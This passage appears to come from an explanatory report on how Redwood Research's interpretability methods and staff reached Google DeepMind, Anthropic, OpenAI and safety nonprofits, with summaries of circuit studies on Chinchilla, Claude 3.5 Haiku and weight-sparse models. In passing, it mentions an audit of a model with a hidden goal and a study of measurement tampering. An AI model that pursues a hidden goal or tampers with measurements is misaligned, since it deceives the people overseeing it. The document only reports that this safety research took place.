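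Influence is easy to overstate in a small field where researchers read the same papers. Good evidence that a method reached a company is a paper from that company that uses the method or cites it for a stated purpose. Good evidence that a person did is a public record that they held a role at Redwood and later worked on interpretability at the company.

### Google DeepMind's study of Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues looked for a circuit in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model has to work out which answer is right, then give its letter. The team studied only the second step, which smaller models couldn't manage. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers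 scored it on the text of the answers. Chinchilla scored 68% on letters and 65% on text.

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. The team calculated how much each one adds directly to the right letter's logit and picked the top 45, which supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. To test all 45 together, the team ran Chinchilla on a question whose answer was, say, B, but replaced the 45 components' outputs with their outputs on a question whose answer was C. If these components carry the choice of letter, the model should then answer C. The swap recovered most of the model's normal performance.

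Lieberum and colleagues credit Redwood for several parts of this. They call the replacement a resampling ablation and refer readers to Chan and colleagues for a discussion of the alternatives. They also cite the name study for patching a single connection and for backup heads, which they suspected of distorting some of their measurements. They describe the test of the 45 components as "essentially a simplified version" of causal scrubbing. It is much simpler, because it checks which components matter, while full causal scrubbing also checks claims about what each component computes.

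The most interesting of the 45 were heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. An earlier head, 24.18, attends to the text of the right answer and supplies information that helps the copying heads find the letter. The team reduced the copying heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". The guess was only partly right, because the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. Like Redwood, DeepMind's researchers had more success finding the important parts than describing what they do.

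Conmy wasn't one of the Chinchilla paper's seven authors, so these methods didn't arrive with him. But the two groups were in close contact. Two of the seven, Tom Lieberum and Neel Nanda, had already written a paper with Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the name study, and Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the work on causal scrubbing. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and Alexandre Variengien, who had both worked at Redwood, commented on a draft of the Chinchilla paper.

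### Arthur Conmy's path to DeepMind

According to his website, Conmy was at Redwood in 2022 and 2023. Later in 2023 he took part in MATS, a mentoring program for new AI safety researchers, did independent research, and interned at the AI safety company Conjecture. He then joined Google DeepMind. His profile on the MATS site lists him on the language model interpretability team there with Nanda. No other former Redwood researcher has such a clear record of moving into interpretability at a major AI company.

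Much of his work there used techniques that didn't come from Redwood. His publications, listed on the ACL Anthology's *Arthur Conmy* page, include Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. According to MATS, he was also one of the core engineers who first added probes to deployed versions of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Redwood surely helped prepare him for this work, but so did his time elsewhere in 2023, when he wrote the copy suppression paper with Nanda and others.

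It is unclear where Conmy works now. His website, where he last updated the list of papers on 2 June 2026, lists his employer as Google DeepMind and describes work on training Gemini to be better aligned. A MATS profile lists Anthropic instead, so he may have changed jobs around that time. The profile includes automating interpretability among his interests but doesn't name his team, so it isn't evidence that he joined Anthropic's interpretability group.

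### Who went to Anthropic

Adam Jermyn, a Redwood collaborator who joined Anthropic, is the closest link between Redwood and Anthropic's interpretability team. He co-wrote Redwood's 2022 paper on how features share neurons, and he is an author of three of Anthropic's main interpretability papers, from 2023, 2024 and 2025. There is no sign that Redwood employed him. The Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D* describes him as an astrophysicist who held a fellowship until 2022 and then became an independent AI researcher.

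Three people with better-documented Redwood roles have no comparable record in interpretability at Anthropic. Kevin Wang, who now goes by Rowan, had the idea for the name study. Ansh Radhakrishnan co-wrote causal scrubbing, and Kshitij Sachan co-wrote the paper on sharing neurons. None of them co-wrote any of the three Anthropic papers. Radhakrishnan went to Anthropic but did a different kind of safety research, studying whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers.

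Fabien Roger's record is also mainly in safety work other than interpretability. He led Redwood's study of measurement tampering, and Jermyn's page on a forum for AI safety research lists Roger as a co-author of Anthropic's 2025 audit of a model with a hidden goal. That audit used interpretability alongside other methods.

Callum McDougall, who co-wrote Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 papers, had a less direct connection to Redwood. He had helped run ARENA, the course based partly on MLAB, and had written the copy suppression paper with Conmy. Redwood's teaching could have reached Anthropic through him, but ARENA took much of its interpretability material from Nanda, who had learned the subject at Anthropic before he attended MLAB.

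### How Anthropic checks its circuits

Anthropic's 2025 method starts by replacing a model's MLPs, the part Redwood found hardest to explain. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a small number of active features. They then drew a graph for each prompt showing how the features affect one another and the model's answer. A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

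With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model, the substitute gave the same next token as the original on half of a set of nontrivial prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed so that the outputs match exactly. But the substitute could still compute the same answer in a different way, so they need to test the graph on the original model.

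The researchers test a graph by changing features and checking whether the effects match it. For "36+59=", the graph shows one set of features working out the last digit and another estimating the size of the total. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95. The estimate of the size remained, but the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. The researchers warned against reading too much into the exact number, because suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning would give 92.

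They also removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted and actual effects were in the same order. A broader test was less encouraging. After a change to one layer, the substitute and the original still responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew quickly in the layers after that.

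Causal scrubbing would instead test whether the explanation is enough to keep the model performing well. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure this for their simplified diagrams, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but dull, such as one that recognizes a math problem. They do calculate how much of the larger graphs comes from features and how much from unexplained error. Changing a feature and checking for a predicted effect is closer to the Stanford group's interchange interventions than to causal scrubbing.

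Ameisen and colleagues describe Redwood's causal scrubbing as "an early principled approach" to evaluating explanations, then mention the problems that Miller and colleagues found with faithfulness scores. They also list Redwood's path patching (misprinted as "patch patching") among the manual techniques that came before automated searches. They object that patching methods usually don't give each connection a simple numerical weight, and that automated versions take a lot of computation.

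Anthropic's method had a gap that patching could have helped fill. Its graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why a head attends where it does. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", the graph shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is how an induction head finds "Sally". The researchers concede that this could count as a regression from earlier methods. Similarly, their graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War didn't show how the model picked out the correct option. DeepMind had used patching to trace part of how Chinchilla does this. Anthropic later made some progress on attention by extending its own graphs.

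### How OpenAI tests its circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make models easier to explain by changing how they are trained. They forced most of a model's weights to be zero, leaving as few as 1 in 1,000 nonzero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They trained small models on Python code and studied 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

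For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it, while holding every other part at its average activation over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. When the team instead removed only the circuit, performance on the tasks collapsed.

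Gao and colleagues say that they drew heavily on causal scrubbing for inspiration, and that some version of it is ultimately necessary for full confidence in a circuit. They also say their own circuits don't fully meet its standard, which they divide into two requirements.

One idea is that activations with the same meaning should be interchangeable. The team tested this by limiting each part to two values, one low and one high. This worked on some tasks but not others. In one circuit, a part needs three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

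The other requirement is that the circuit should still work under resampling ablation of everything outside it, which early experiments showed is a much harder test than mean ablation. The team argues that the difference isn't too serious. Putting a model into an unnatural state should usually hurt its performance, so averages are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. The name circuit gives some reason to doubt this, since it scored higher with averages than with resampling. However, the name study averaged over sentences with the same template, so its averages could give the circuit information about the type of task. OpenAI's circuits couldn't get that information from averages taken over all kinds of code.

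The team also rejected ordinary activation patching for its main tests because patched circuits could score well while missing an essential part, a problem Redwood's researchers would have recognized. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a string or a set. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

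One of OpenAI's results resembles Redwood's study of parentheses. OpenAI's model determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, much as head 0.0 did in Redwood's model. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is a small example of using an explanation to find inputs that a model gets wrong, although OpenAI found the circuit with its own search method.

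Sparse models of this kind are a long way from commercial use. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect them ever to be as efficient.

### Nonprofits, a university and a funder

More of the causal scrubbing team went to nonprofits than to AI companies. At least three of the method's eight authors left Redwood Research for other nonprofits. By January 2023, Chan was at METR, then called ARC Evals, testing what language models can do. Goldowsky-Dill was at Apollo Research by January 2025, when he co-wrote the review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. Adrià Garriga-Alonso continued in interpretability at FAR.AI. His FAR.AI biography mentions a study of how a small network plans its moves in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

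Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood while teaching at Berkeley, co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Max Nadeau, who had helped recruit for REMIX, moved to Open Philanthropy, where he co-wrote a guide to 21 areas of technical safety research for a funding round of about $40 million. This work gave him some influence over what other people study, but it isn't evidence that they use Redwood's methods.

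### What the companies could have found elsewhere

The table separates documented use from looser connections.

| Method or person | Destination | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling ablation and a simplified causal scrubbing test | Google DeepMind | Lieberum and colleagues used both on Chinchilla and credited Redwood | Strong |
| Causal scrubbing | OpenAI | Gao and colleagues took it as a standard but mainly used mean ablation | Moderate |
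| Causal scrubbing and path patching | Anthropic | Ameisen and colleagues discuss them as earlier work and validate graphs in other ways | Weak |
| Arthur Conmy | Google DeepMind | Public profiles show both roles | Strong |
| Adam Jermyn | Anthropic | Co-wrote a Redwood paper, then several Anthropic interpretability papers; no record of a job at Redwood | Moderate |
| Callum McDougall | Anthropic | Helped run ARENA, which drew on MLAB | Weak |
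| Wang, Radhakrishnan and Sachan | Anthropic | Redwood papers, but not the three Anthropic interpretability papers | Not shown |

Even in the strong cases, it is unclear how much would have been different without Redwood. Anthropic influenced Redwood first, by sharing unpublished work that helped persuade it to take up interpretability. Anthropic also influenced DeepMind more directly than Redwood did. Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that he became interested in the field through Chris Olah's work on image models. He later worked for Olah at Anthropic, and was about to join DeepMind when he appeared on the podcast AXRP in 2023.

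The companies could also draw on older methods. Lieberum and colleagues trace the general idea of patching to Judea Pearl, and cite a 2022 study that used it to find where a model stores facts. They mention the Stanford group's tests as an alternative to Redwood's. OpenAI's search for small circuits resembles a method that Steven Cao and colleagues published in 2021, before Redwood's program had produced anything. DeepMind and OpenAI could almost certainly have found important components without Redwood. Redwood's more distinctive contribution was a stricter standard for confirming an explanation, which made OpenAI's researchers more open about what their circuits hadn't shown.

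Redwood had little to do with the development of sparse autoencoders, the companies' largest interpretability effort of 2023 and 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published major work on them. The underlying technique came from neuroscience, where researchers had used it to analyze recordings of neurons. Redwood's paper on sharing neurons addressed the problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to solve, but the Chinchilla and weight-sparse papers both cite Anthropic's toy model of that problem and not Redwood's.

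Later work on autoencoders reused a procedure from the name study. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) built circuits from autoencoder features instead of whole heads. It tested each circuit as the name study had, by holding everything outside the circuit at its average for each token position. On subject–verb agreement, about 100 nodes accounted for most of a 70-million-parameter model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because some of the 100 nodes were catch-all terms for whatever the autoencoders missed. The rest of the method came from elsewhere. The measure of each feature's importance goes back to Pearl and to Jesse Vig's work on language models, and the fast method for estimating it builds on Nanda's attribution patching. Sam Marks did this research at Northeastern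 University before he joined Anthropic.
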